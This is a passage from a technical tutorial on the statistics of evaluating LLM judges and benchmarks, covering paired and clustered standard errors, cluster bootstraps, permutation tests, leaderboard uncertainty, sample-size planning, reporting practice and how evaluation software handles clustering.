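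This would be hard to see from the judges' separate intervals, which run from 45% to 95% for Judge A and from 41% to 89% for Judge B. The intervals overlap almost completely, but most of their width comes from question difficulty that affects both judges.

Miller gives the general formula for paired scores in clusters. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two scores on row *i* and *d̄* is the average difference, then

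SE²(paired, clustered) = (1/*n*²) × Σ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)(*d*ⱼ − *d̄*),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of rows in the same cluster, including each row paired with itself. This is the clustered standard error from before, applied to differences instead of scores. For Judges A and B it gives 0.032, and the usual correction for ten sources raises that to 0.033.

The result depends only on each question's total difference. On question 5, each judge got one verdict wrong, and the result is the same whether or not it was the same verdict. A paired formula that treated the 40 rows as independent would instead give a standard error that ranged from 0.034, if the two judges' errors coincided as often as possible, to 0.093, if they coincided as rarely as possible.

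Miller also gives a shortcut for readers who have only the two standard errors and a correlation:

SE²(paired) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × *r*.

When the standard errors are clustered and the sources are equal in size, *r* has to be the correlation between the two judges' question averages, which is 0.95 in this example. The correlation between single verdicts could be as low as 0.21, and using that value would give a standard error of 0.137.

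If the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − *r*. (Miller states in a worked example that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half.) Correlated errors therefore make comparisons between judges more precise, although they make a vote among several judges less reliable. With the average correlation of 0.391 from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the standard error of a typical comparison would be about 22% smaller than if the judges scored separate items.

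### Redrawing or swapping whole questions

The *paired cluster bootstrap* works like the cluster bootstrap for one judge, except that each drawn source includes both judges' rows. Each redraw gives a difference between the two judges' scores, and the interval spans the middle 95% of these differences.

In the redraw used earlier (questions 3, 10, 6, 1, 10, 8, 2, 5, 9 and 4), Judge A scores 62.5% and Judge B scores 60%, so the difference is 2.5 points. Drawing a separate set of questions for each judge would lose the pairing and give roughly the unpaired standard error again. Using the same redrawn questions for both judges also works for kappa or F1.

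For Judges A and B, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 12.5 points. It can't extend below zero because Judge B didn't do better than Judge A on any of the ten questions. The judges tie in the about 11% of redraws that contain neither question 4 nor question 7.

Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, described this kind of bootstrap for pairs of translation systems. Both systems translated the same 300 sentences. Koehn resampled those sentences 1,000 times and each time computed both systems' BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation. BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so the ordinary formula for a standard error doesn't apply. If one system scored higher in at least 95% of the resamples, Koehn counted it as better.

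Koehn checked the method on 100 test sets, using the scores on 30,000 sentences as the truth. The method detected a true difference of 2.0 BLEU points in 65 of the 100 sets. When the true difference was 0.5 points, it reached a conclusion in 13 sets and was wrong in one. The 95% rule is slightly less strict than requiring a 95% interval to exclude zero, which takes about 97.5% of redraws on one side. Judge A wins about 89% of redraws, so it meets neither standard.

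A permutation test can also compare two judges. In each round, the analyst tosses a coin for every source and, on tails, swaps the two judges' names on all of that source's rows. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the absolute overall difference is at least as large as in the original data.

Swapping the names reverses the sign of a question's difference. When all sources have the same number of rows, this swapping is the same as the wild cluster bootstrap from the previous section, applied to the differences with zero as the candidate value.

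Only questions 4 and 7 affect the result for Judges A and B, because swapping the judges' names changes nothing on a question where they tie. The two coins can fall in four ways, two of which give a difference of 5 points in either direction, so the p-value is 0.5. The t distribution gives a p-value of 0.17. The gap between these p-values is a warning that the narrow paired interval relies on only two questions.

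The judges would have to differ on at least six questions for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The number of questions on which two judges differ is therefore worth checking, because very similar judges can differ on only a few questions even in a large benchmark.

According to *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a guide for translation researchers, the machine translation scoring tool SacreBLEU has included both the bootstrap and a random-swap test since version 2.0, and the two usually lead to the same conclusions. An analyst with several rows per source still has to make sure the software redraws or swaps whole sources.

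### Why one judge's design effect doesn't fit a comparison

A design effect measured for one judge's average can be badly wrong for a difference. Suppose each judge has *n* rows, *m* per question, with the same row variance σ² and the same within-source correlation ρ. Let *c* be the average correlation between a row from one judge and a row from the other on the same question. The variance of the difference is then

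(2σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ − *mc*].

The first two terms in the brackets are the design effect for one judge. The third term subtracts what the judges have in common, and it can bring the total below 1. With four rows per question and ρ = 0.4, the design effect for a single judge is 2.2, but the design effect for the difference depends on *c*:

| Correlation between the judges' rows (*c*) | Design effect for the difference |
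|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the last case, applying the single-judge design effect of 2.2 would make the interval nearly twice as wide as it should be.

In *Who Gets Named*, four models each answered the same 120 prompts five times, and each row records whether the response named an individual professional, such as an estate agent. The correlation of 0.258 and the design effect of 5.9 mentioned earlier apply to averages over whole prompts, with 20 responses each. For comparing models, the shared prompts act as *blocks*, groups within which the study can compare the models directly. The study leaves the design effect out of these comparisons because including it "would correct in the wrong direction".

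The table gives the gap between two models in standard errors, calculated in three ways. The middle method compares the models within each prompt and then combines the results across prompts.

| Comparison | Gap | All responses independent | Compared within prompts | With a design effect of 5.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (38.0%) and Perplexity Sonar Pro (34.0%) | 4.0 points | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
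| GPT-5.6 Sol (21.8%) and Gemini 3.6 Flash (9.3%) | 12.5 points | 6.0 | 6.9 | 2.5 |

The formula above predicts about this much improvement. If two responses to a prompt are equally similar whether they come from the same model or from different ones, *c* equals ρ and the term in brackets reduces to 1 − ρ, or 0.74. That would raise 1.4 to 1.7 and 6.0 to 6.9.

However, the within-prompt permutation test in *Who Gets Named* assumes that one model's five responses to a prompt are no more alike than responses from different models, because it shuffles single responses among the prompt's 20. The standard errors in the middle column rely on the same assumption. If Grok usually names someone on certain prompts and Perplexity usually does so on others, both methods count five repeats of one tendency as five separate pieces of evidence.

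In the worst case, where a model's five responses to a prompt always match, the within-prompt figures would be three times too large. Even then, the other three models would name people significantly more often than Gemini, and Grok would name them significantly more often than GPT. But the gap between Perplexity and GPT would fall from 5.8 standard errors to 1.9, just below the usual significance threshold. Swapping all five of a model's responses to a prompt together avoids the problem.

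In another comparison from the same study, clustering by prompt does widen the interval. Nine of the study's questions appear both in English and in a local language. The models named someone in 36.7% of 180 responses to the English prompts and 15.6% of 180 responses to the translations. Treating the 360 responses as independent gives a p-value of 0.000007. Applying a design effect for these prompts raises it to 0.074, and a permutation test that swaps whole prompts within the nine pairs gives 0.095.

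Each prompt is in only one language, so whatever its 20 responses have in common affects only one side of the language comparison, but both sides of the model comparison. An analyst therefore needs to check whether the thing being compared varies within sources or between them. Translations of the same question can still share some difficulty, so the permutation test keeps each of the nine pairs together.

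### Which unit to redraw

Benchmark comparisons have no common standard for which unit to resample. Studies use sentences, votes, pairs of answers, prompts or tasks, and some try more than one.

Koehn's bootstrap redrew single sentences, but only after he had shown when this is safe. When each test set was a block of 300 consecutive sentences, one system's BLEU score ranged from 21 to 37 across 100 sets. When the 300 sentences were evenly spaced through the corpus, it ranged from 27 to 31. A range four times as wide suggests a design effect of around 16, and in blocks of 300, a correlation of only about 0.05 between sentences in the same block is enough to produce that. With the spread-out sets, bootstrap intervals for the system's score contained its score on all 30,000 sentences 97 times out of 100. A test set made of whole documents would need a bootstrap that redraws documents.

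*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* resamples individual human votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench to see how many are needed to detect a preference between two models. Resampling individual votes is reasonable for Chatbot Arena, where prompts rarely repeat, but riskier for MT-Bench, where all the votes concern the same 80 questions. The paper's claim that dependence between judgments "can only reduce effective sample size" is not true when the correlation is negative.

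Wang and colleagues computed confidence intervals in two ways for Lit2Test, their benchmark of research proposals. They combined the pairwise results into one score per model with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strengths from wins and losses. They then computed the intervals by resampling either the 1,200 pairs or the 200 contexts, which are the sets of papers behind the pairs.

| Model | Score | Interval width, redrawing pairs | Interval width, redrawing contexts | Increase |
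|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.26 | 0.268 | 0.299 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.248 | 0.302 | 22% |
| GLM-5 | −0.73 | 0.245 | 0.311 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.28 | 0.277 | 0.333 | 20% |

The ranking was the same in all 10,000 redraws with either unit. The closest two models are 0.52 apart and the intervals are about 0.3 wide, so slightly wider or narrower intervals could hardly change the order of those models.

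A direct contest between two models needs no clustering, because any two models meet only once per context. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90 contexts and lost in 38. The other 72 were undecided because the judge changed its verdict or declared a tie when the order of the proposals changed. Counting all undecided contests as ties kept the ranking, but giving them all to the lower-ranked model would reverse this result to 90–110. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the judge's inconsistency could affect the ranking more than the choice between pairs and contexts as the unit of analysis.

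*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* resamples whole prompts, so the four answers the judge chooses from for each prompt stay together.

The study also compared two ways of using the same judge, GPT-5, on 7,000 pairs of answers. With a tie counted as half right, the judge's preference matched the reference 60.5% of the time when it scored each answer separately and 80.6% when it compared the two directly. Each prompt had at most five answers, and so at most ten pairs. Even if the difference between the two methods were identical for every pair from a prompt, the standard error of the 20-point gain would be at most about 4 points, so the gain is clear whether an analyst resamples pairs or whole prompts.

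### New systems as well as new questions

Some studies test whether a judge or an automatic metric ranks systems in the same order as humans. The result depends on both the systems and the questions in the test. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, examined this for metrics that score summaries. The scores in such a study form a table with one row per system and one column per input document, and a bootstrap can resample the rows, the columns or both.

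To compare these options, they repeatedly split both the systems and the documents in half. They used one half to compute a 95% interval for the correlation between the metric's average score for each system and the average human score. They then checked whether the interval contained the correlation in the other half, which had different systems and documents.

| What the bootstrap redraws | 58 systems, 48 inputs | 16 systems, 100 inputs | 25 systems, 100 inputs |
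|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

A correct 95% interval would contain the correlation in the second half only about 83% of the time, because that correlation has its own sampling error. Deutsch and colleagues compare these figures with 95%, which is too high a target, and conclude that redrawing both systems and inputs is best. Measured against 83%, redrawing both works well on the first data set but gives intervals that are too wide on the other two. Redrawing only the systems comes fairly close on all three. Redrawing only the inputs is clearly inadequate for a claim about new systems.

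The same applies to a judge that people will use to rank future models. A test with thousands of questions but only 16 models is a small sample of models, so the interval can be very wide. For ROUGE-2, a metric based on overlapping word pairs, the interval on the data set with 16 models implied that the metric puts two models in the wrong order between 9% and 54% of the time.

Deutsch and colleagues compared pairs of metrics using permutation tests that swap the two metrics' scores by system, by input document or separately for every summary. They recommend swapping every summary separately because this test detected more real differences than the paired bootstrap or *Williams' test*, a formula for comparing two correlations. However, their simulation did not measure how often the tests reported a false difference. Separate swaps also treat all summaries of a document as independent, which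 is the same problem as shuffling single responses in *Who Gets Named*. Swapping by document is safer for a claim about new documents.

In machine translation, Deutsch and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the metrics competition at WMT, the field's main conference, had settled on Williams' test. The test assumes normally distributed scores. It detected almost no differences between metrics in their simulation, though they expected it to do better in translation, where metrics agree more closely with humans. Another option is to count how often a metric ranks two systems in the same order as humans do. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes a refinement called soft pairwise accuracy. This measure varied less when the number of systems or human ratings changed, and it produced more significant differences between metrics. Finding more significant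 differences is an improvement only if the false positive rate stays at its intended level.

### Leaderboards

A leaderboard compares many models at once, and readers pay most attention to the one in first place. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the top places depend on which tasks happen to be in the test. One of its examples is a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems and 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Two systems tied for first at 79.2%, and the third scored 78.8%.

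Their bootstrap draws 268 tasks with replacement from the 500, keeps every system's result on each drawn task, and reranks the systems. It repeats this 5,000 times. They draw fewer than 500 tasks because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for rankings when systems are nearly tied. They group into a top tier systems whose 80% ranges of plausible ranks share at least one rank.

They also tried two alternatives. One redraws tasks separately within each repository, which keeps the mix of repositories almost the same. The other is a wild cluster bootstrap that shifts the results for all tasks from a repository together.

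| Method | Chance of first place: first leader | Second leader | Third system | Systems in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks redrawn from all repositories | 30.5% | 29.0% | 26.4% | 13 |
| Tasks redrawn within repositories | 29.0% | 29.4% | 26.2% | 12 |
| Clustered by repository | 30.6% | 29.1% | 33.8% | 4 |

None of the three methods identifies a clear winner. With clustering, the third-place system becomes the most likely to come first, possibly because its results depend more on which repositories are in the test.

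The drop from 13 systems to 4 in the top tier could come mostly from a difference in sample size rather than from clustering. Drawing only 268 tasks makes the scores about 1.4 times as noisy as they are with all 500, while the clustered method keeps the noise level of the full sample. A fair comparison would use the same effective sample size for both methods.

Clustering had a clearer effect on Tau2 Telecom, a test of customer-service agents. When Xu and colleagues clustered the 114 tasks by type of problem, the leader's chance of first place fell from 94.3% to 75.5%. But there are only three types, which is too few for the 75.5% to be reliable.

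Ranking models also introduces a bias that no interval for a single model corrects. The model in first place probably got there partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high, an effect known as the *winner's curse*. Xu and colleagues measured this effect on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The top score was off by 2.4 points on average, and their correction reduced this to 0.7 points. For SWE-bench Verified, they estimate that the leaders' scores are 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

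If a team tests 25 judges and keeps the best one, that judge's accuracy will probably be lower on new questions. An ordinary paired interval for the top two judges is also too optimistic if the team picked those two after seeing the results. Scoring the top judges again on new source questions solves both problems. New rows from the old questions would not, because a judge that scored well partly because those questions happened to suit it would keep that advantage.

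Two of the 14 benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, rely on a language-model judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and 208 models, three of them in the top tier. WildBench has 988 prompts and 63 models, two of them in the top tier. For both, Xu and colleagues redraw the instructions or prompts but keep the published answers and verdicts fixed. Their tiers therefore describe how the ranking might change with new prompts, but not with a rerun of the judge or a different judge.

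## Planning and reporting a judge evaluation

A team fixes much of the width of its interval before it runs the judge, when it decides how many sources to collect and how many rows to take from each. With *G* sources of *m* rows each and a single-row variance of σ², the variance of the average is, as before,

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*]/*G*.

Extra rows per source shrink only the second term in the brackets, so the variance can't fall below σ²ρ/*G*.

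The next table shows this floor for a judge with the same 70% agreement as Judge A (σ² = 0.21) and a within-source correlation of 0.4.

| Questions | Rows per question | Total rows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.072 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.095 |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.092 |

Ten questions with unlimited rows are only as informative as 25 questions with one row each. (Judge A's measured figure, 0.111, includes the correction for having only ten questions.)

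Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) expresses the floor in terms of interval width. Using *m* rows per source question instead of one multiplies the width by √[(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*], which never falls below √ρ. At ρ = 0.4, five rows per question narrow the interval by 28%, and no number of rows could narrow it by more than 37%. The paper suggests starting with three or five runs per input, or using a pilot to check whether extra runs are worthwhile.

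If the extra rows would only repeat the same verdict, using the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible next word may reduce the variance to the floor without them. Miller recommends using these probabilities as scores when the model answers in one word without reasoning first. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, which makes ρ one third. Asking each question six times cuts the variance by five ninths, while using the probabilities cuts it by two thirds, the most that any number of repeats could achieve.

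Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also removes the variation between runs, but Miller advises against using it to gain precision. In a true-or-false version of the same example, a temperature of zero makes the model always right or always wrong on each question. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the score is no more precise than one based on a single random answer per question.

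### The cheapest number of rows per source

Suppose a new source costs *C* and each row from it costs *c*. A budget *B* then pays for *B*/(*C* + *mc*) sources. With that number in place of *G*, the variance is

(σ²/*B*) × [*C*ρ + *c*(1 − ρ) + *mc*ρ + *C*(1 − ρ)/*m*].

Only the last two terms depend on *m*. One rises with *m* and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

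*m* = √[(*C*/*c*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

Human labels are often the main cost. Suppose a team tests a judge on summaries of long documents. An annotator who earns $60 an hour needs eight minutes to read a document and two minutes to label each summary of it, and the judge's verdict costs about a cent. Each document therefore costs $8, and each row (one summary) adds about $2. With ρ = 0.4, the formula gives √(4 × 1.5), or 2.4 summaries per document. The table shows what $1,200 would buy, excluding the judge's cost.

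| Summaries per document | Documents | Human labels | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 8.2 points |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 7.5 points |
| 3 | 85 | 255 | 7.5 points |
| 4 | 75 | 300 | 7.7 points |
| 10 | 42 | 420 | 9.4 points |

The plan with the most labels is the least precise. Two, three or four summaries per document give almost the same precision, so the team doesn't need to know ρ exactly. For any ρ between 0.1 and 0.7, three summaries per document would give an interval at most about 6% wider than the best possible one.

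The best number of rows per source depends on the costs. If the sources were short questions from an existing log, *C* would be close to zero and the team should take one row from each. For repeated verdicts on one summary per document, a new labelled document costs $10 and another run of the judge costs a cent. If repeats have a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives about ten runs. Those ten runs would narrow the interval by less than 5%, so they are worth doing only because they cost so little.

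### What extra rows added in real studies

Zhou and colleagues measured how much repeated runs can reduce the variance of a score, using models that attempted 99 programming problems five times each. The largest possible reduction factor, which they call the "variance ceiling", equals 1/ρ. Across 14 models, its median was 1.34 and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited runs would therefore narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the highest ceiling. With a second, shorter prompt, the median was 1.29.

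They also derived the allocation formula in a different notation and applied it to their data. Repeating runs is worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem is the best choice when a new problem costs about 88 runs. Compared with the best plan, staying with five runs would widen the interval by only 1.3% if problems cost ten times more than that, and by 9% if they cost ten times less.

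Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to estimate ρ, which is impossible with one run per problem. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. Such a pilot gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling. The estimate was off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, while the median ceiling is only 0.34 above 1. The results all come from runs at temperature 0.3. At a higher temperature, the runs would probably differ more, and repeating them would help more.

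The floor is also high for judges' scores. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had three models answer each of the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and five judges scored every answer. The variance between questions was four to eight times the variance between one model's answers to the same question. With the judges' own inconsistency included, their figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between a judge's scores for two answers to the same question. For a fixed number of judge calls, they recommend one answer per question. This recommendation ignores the effort of adding questions, which is rarely negligible when people write them by hand.

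Adding more questions or answers doesn't remove a judge's own leniency. In the same study, a single judge's bias towards one model differed from its bias towards another by up to 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges, so that each of the five judges scores 16 of the 80 questions. This cancels the differences between the judges and requires no more scores than using one judge, but it can't remove a bias that all five share.

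A pilot can show which of these additions would help most. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much of the variance comes from questions, prompts, judges and repeats, then projects the standard error of each possible design. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that spent the same budget on new questions and, once those ran out, on new wordings of the prompt.

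The best addition was different on AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which judges label responses as safe or unsafe. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each lowered the projected standard error by 49% but required nine times as many judge calls. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats lowered it by only another 5% and required 120 times as many calls as the single-judge, single-prompt setup.

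The 44% matters for claims about judges in general, but not for claims about one particular judge. The study counts 141 responses from four models to 36 prompts as separate items. If responses to the same prompt are correlated, the study understates how much new prompts would help.

### The smallest difference a study can detect

Before comparing two judges, a team can check whether the study is large enough to find a difference that matters. The usual standard is 80% *power*, which means that a real difference of a given size would be statistically significant in 80% of repeated studies. For a 5% significance test, the smallest difference that meets this standard is

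δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the paired difference.

Miller breaks the standard error into parts that a team can estimate from earlier data. Let ω² be the variance across questions of the true difference between models A and B, σ²(A) and σ²(B) their average variances between runs, and *K* the number of runs per question. With *n* independent questions,

δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ²(A)/*K* + σ²(B)/*K*)/*n*].

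Miller uses this formula to calculate that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no variation between runs. The example sets ω² to 1/9, but its assumptions (evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 727. In a second example, with 198 questions, increasing the runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the corrected ω², it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

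For clustered questions, Miller replaces each of the three variances with a version that includes the cross-products within a cluster. When every source has the same number of rows, there is a shorter route:

δ = 2.8 × (standard deviation of the source differences)/√*G*.

For Judges A and B, the ten differences have a standard deviation of 10.5 points. The formula puts the smallest reliably detectable gap at 9.3 points, and using t multipliers to account for the small number of questions raises it to about 10.5. Reliably detecting the observed gap of 5 points would take about 35 questions, though that number is uncertain because the two judges differed on only two questions.

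Extra rows per source help more when comparing two judges than when estimating one judge's accuracy, because pairing removes part of the variation that rows from the same source share. The next table uses the same σ² and ρ as before and assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the two judges' rows on the same question.

| Questions | Rows per question | Half-width for one judge | Smallest detectable difference |
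|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9.0 points | 15.2 points |
| 100 | 4 | 6.7 points | 9.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 6.1 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| 400 | 1 | 4.5 points | 7.6 points |

Going from one row to four narrows the interval for one judge by 26% but lowers the smallest detectable difference between two judges by 40%, so the best number of rows is higher for a comparison. In the allocation formula, the ρ in the denominator becomes ρ minus the correlation between the two judges' rows. For the summaries, if labels are still the main cost, the formula gives √(4 × 0.6/0.1), or about five rows per document instead of two or three.

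Many published rankings have too little statistical power to separate neighbouring models. In Zhou and colleagues' ranking of 16 models, paired confidence intervals that accounted for clustering separated only 3 of the 15 neighbouring pairs.

### What to report

Most benchmark papers leave out even the basics. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 of them in which only 16% reported any statistics. For a judge evaluation with several rows per source, readers need the following to check an interval or reuse the result:

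- The number of rows and the number of sources, and how much the number of rows varies between sources.
- The clustering unit and the reason for choosing it, including how the team selected the sources and which new ones the claim is meant to cover.
- The row-level and source-level standard errors.
- The estimate of ρ, preferably with its own interval, so that other teams can use it to plan their studies.
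- The method behind the interval. For a formula, this includes the multiplier. For a bootstrap, it includes the unit that the analyst redrew and the number of redraws.
- Everything the study held fixed, such as the judge's version, the prompt, the temperature, the answers and the human labels.

Miller suggests a compact table for the first three, with columns for the number of questions and the number of clusters, and the clustered standard error in parentheses under each score. To compare two models, the suggested table gives the paired difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between their scores.

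The list of what was fixed shows which kinds of uncertainty the interval leaves out. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored the choice of judge and prompt had lower coverage as the number of items grew, because more items don't reduce the error from using a single judge and prompt.

When a study corrects judge scores with human labels, Arawjo also asks the team to report how it sampled the labelled items, the agreement between annotators, the correlation between judge and human scores, and the effective sample size after correction. The team should confirm that it did not tune the judge on the same labels. If it did, the judge will look more accurate on those items than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

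### How software handles clustering

Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can compute clustered intervals, but the user has to request them. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, setting `cluster` in the `stderr()` function to the name of a data field gives a clustered standard error. The `ci()` function has the same option and then uses a t multiplier based on the number of clusters, or a cluster bootstrap if the user selects one. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* lists a plain `stderr()` as the default for both of Inspect's built-in judges, `model_graded_qa` and `model_graded_fact`.

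By default, Inspect handles repeated runs of the same item by averaging them before it computes most statistics. But it can't account for different items coming from the same document unless the user names the field that links them. The example in the documentation clusters a science test by category, which would be the wrong level if the categories are a fixed list and the claim is about new questions in those categories. The documentation also suggests checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap, which is a poor test when both models answered the same questions.

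The Python library evalci handles clustering in a separate function, `cluster_ci`, which resamples whole clusters (Chandrahas, 2026) and, according to the library's PyPI page, takes the cluster labels as an argument. The page shows no such argument for `ci`, which computes ordinary intervals, or for `compare`, which tests two models. The paired test in `compare` flips the sign of each item's difference separately, so it treats items as independent. To compare two judges on clustered data, an analyst can subtract their scores row by row and pass the differences to `cluster_ci`.

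The planning function in evalci also needs care because its `rho` setting describes the extent to which two models succeed on the same items, not how similar the rows from one source are. A team with clustered data could enter the correct within-source correlation as `rho` and get the wrong sample size.

Arawjo's package evalstats expects a table with a column that identifies each input and an optional column for runs. With three or more runs, its bootstrap redraws inputs and then runs within each input, according to the package's PyPI page. This is the two-stage method, which makes intervals somewhat too wide when clustering is weak. An analyst can use the source question as the input and number its rows as runs, but the table has no column for a further level such as documents. Arawjo leaves validation of the intervals for repeated runs to future work. The package also can't yet combine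 these intervals with its correction for judge errors, though the glide library offers a clustered correction.

According to its PyPI page, a smaller package called *evalconfidence* prints the ordinary and clustered standard errors side by side, along with their ratio, and detects repeated runs automatically.

As a simple safeguard, a team can make the cluster argument mandatory in its own code. A function that computes an interval would then require a source label for each score and stop with an error if any label were missing. An analyst who believes the rows are independent could still give every row its own label, but would have to do so deliberately. The function should also print the number of rows and sources, which would have exposed the labelling mistake in *JudgeSense*. A mandatory argument doesn't ensure that the analyst chooses the right clustering level, but it prevents the most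 common error, which is not considering clustering at all.

### A result before and after correction

A typical report of the results for Judges A and B might read:

> Judge A agreed with human labels on 70% of 40 verdicts (95% interval 56% to 84%), significantly more often than chance. It outperformed Judge B, which agreed on 65%.

The same data support a more modest report:

> Judge A agreed with human labels on 70% of 40 verdicts, four on each of ten questions. The analysis clusters by question because the questions were written separately and the claim is about new questions of the same kind. The standard error is 11.1 points, compared with 7.2 if the verdicts were independent. Using the clustered standard error and a t multiplier for ten questions, the 95% interval is 45% to 95%, so the result does not show that the judge does better than 50%. The estimated within-question correlation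 is 0.40 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.75). Judge B agreed on 65% of its verdicts on the same questions. The paired difference is 5 points (95% interval −2.5 to 12.5), and a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 10.5 points or more. Both judges used one model version and one prompt, with a single set of answers and human labels, and the intervals do not cover changes in any of these.
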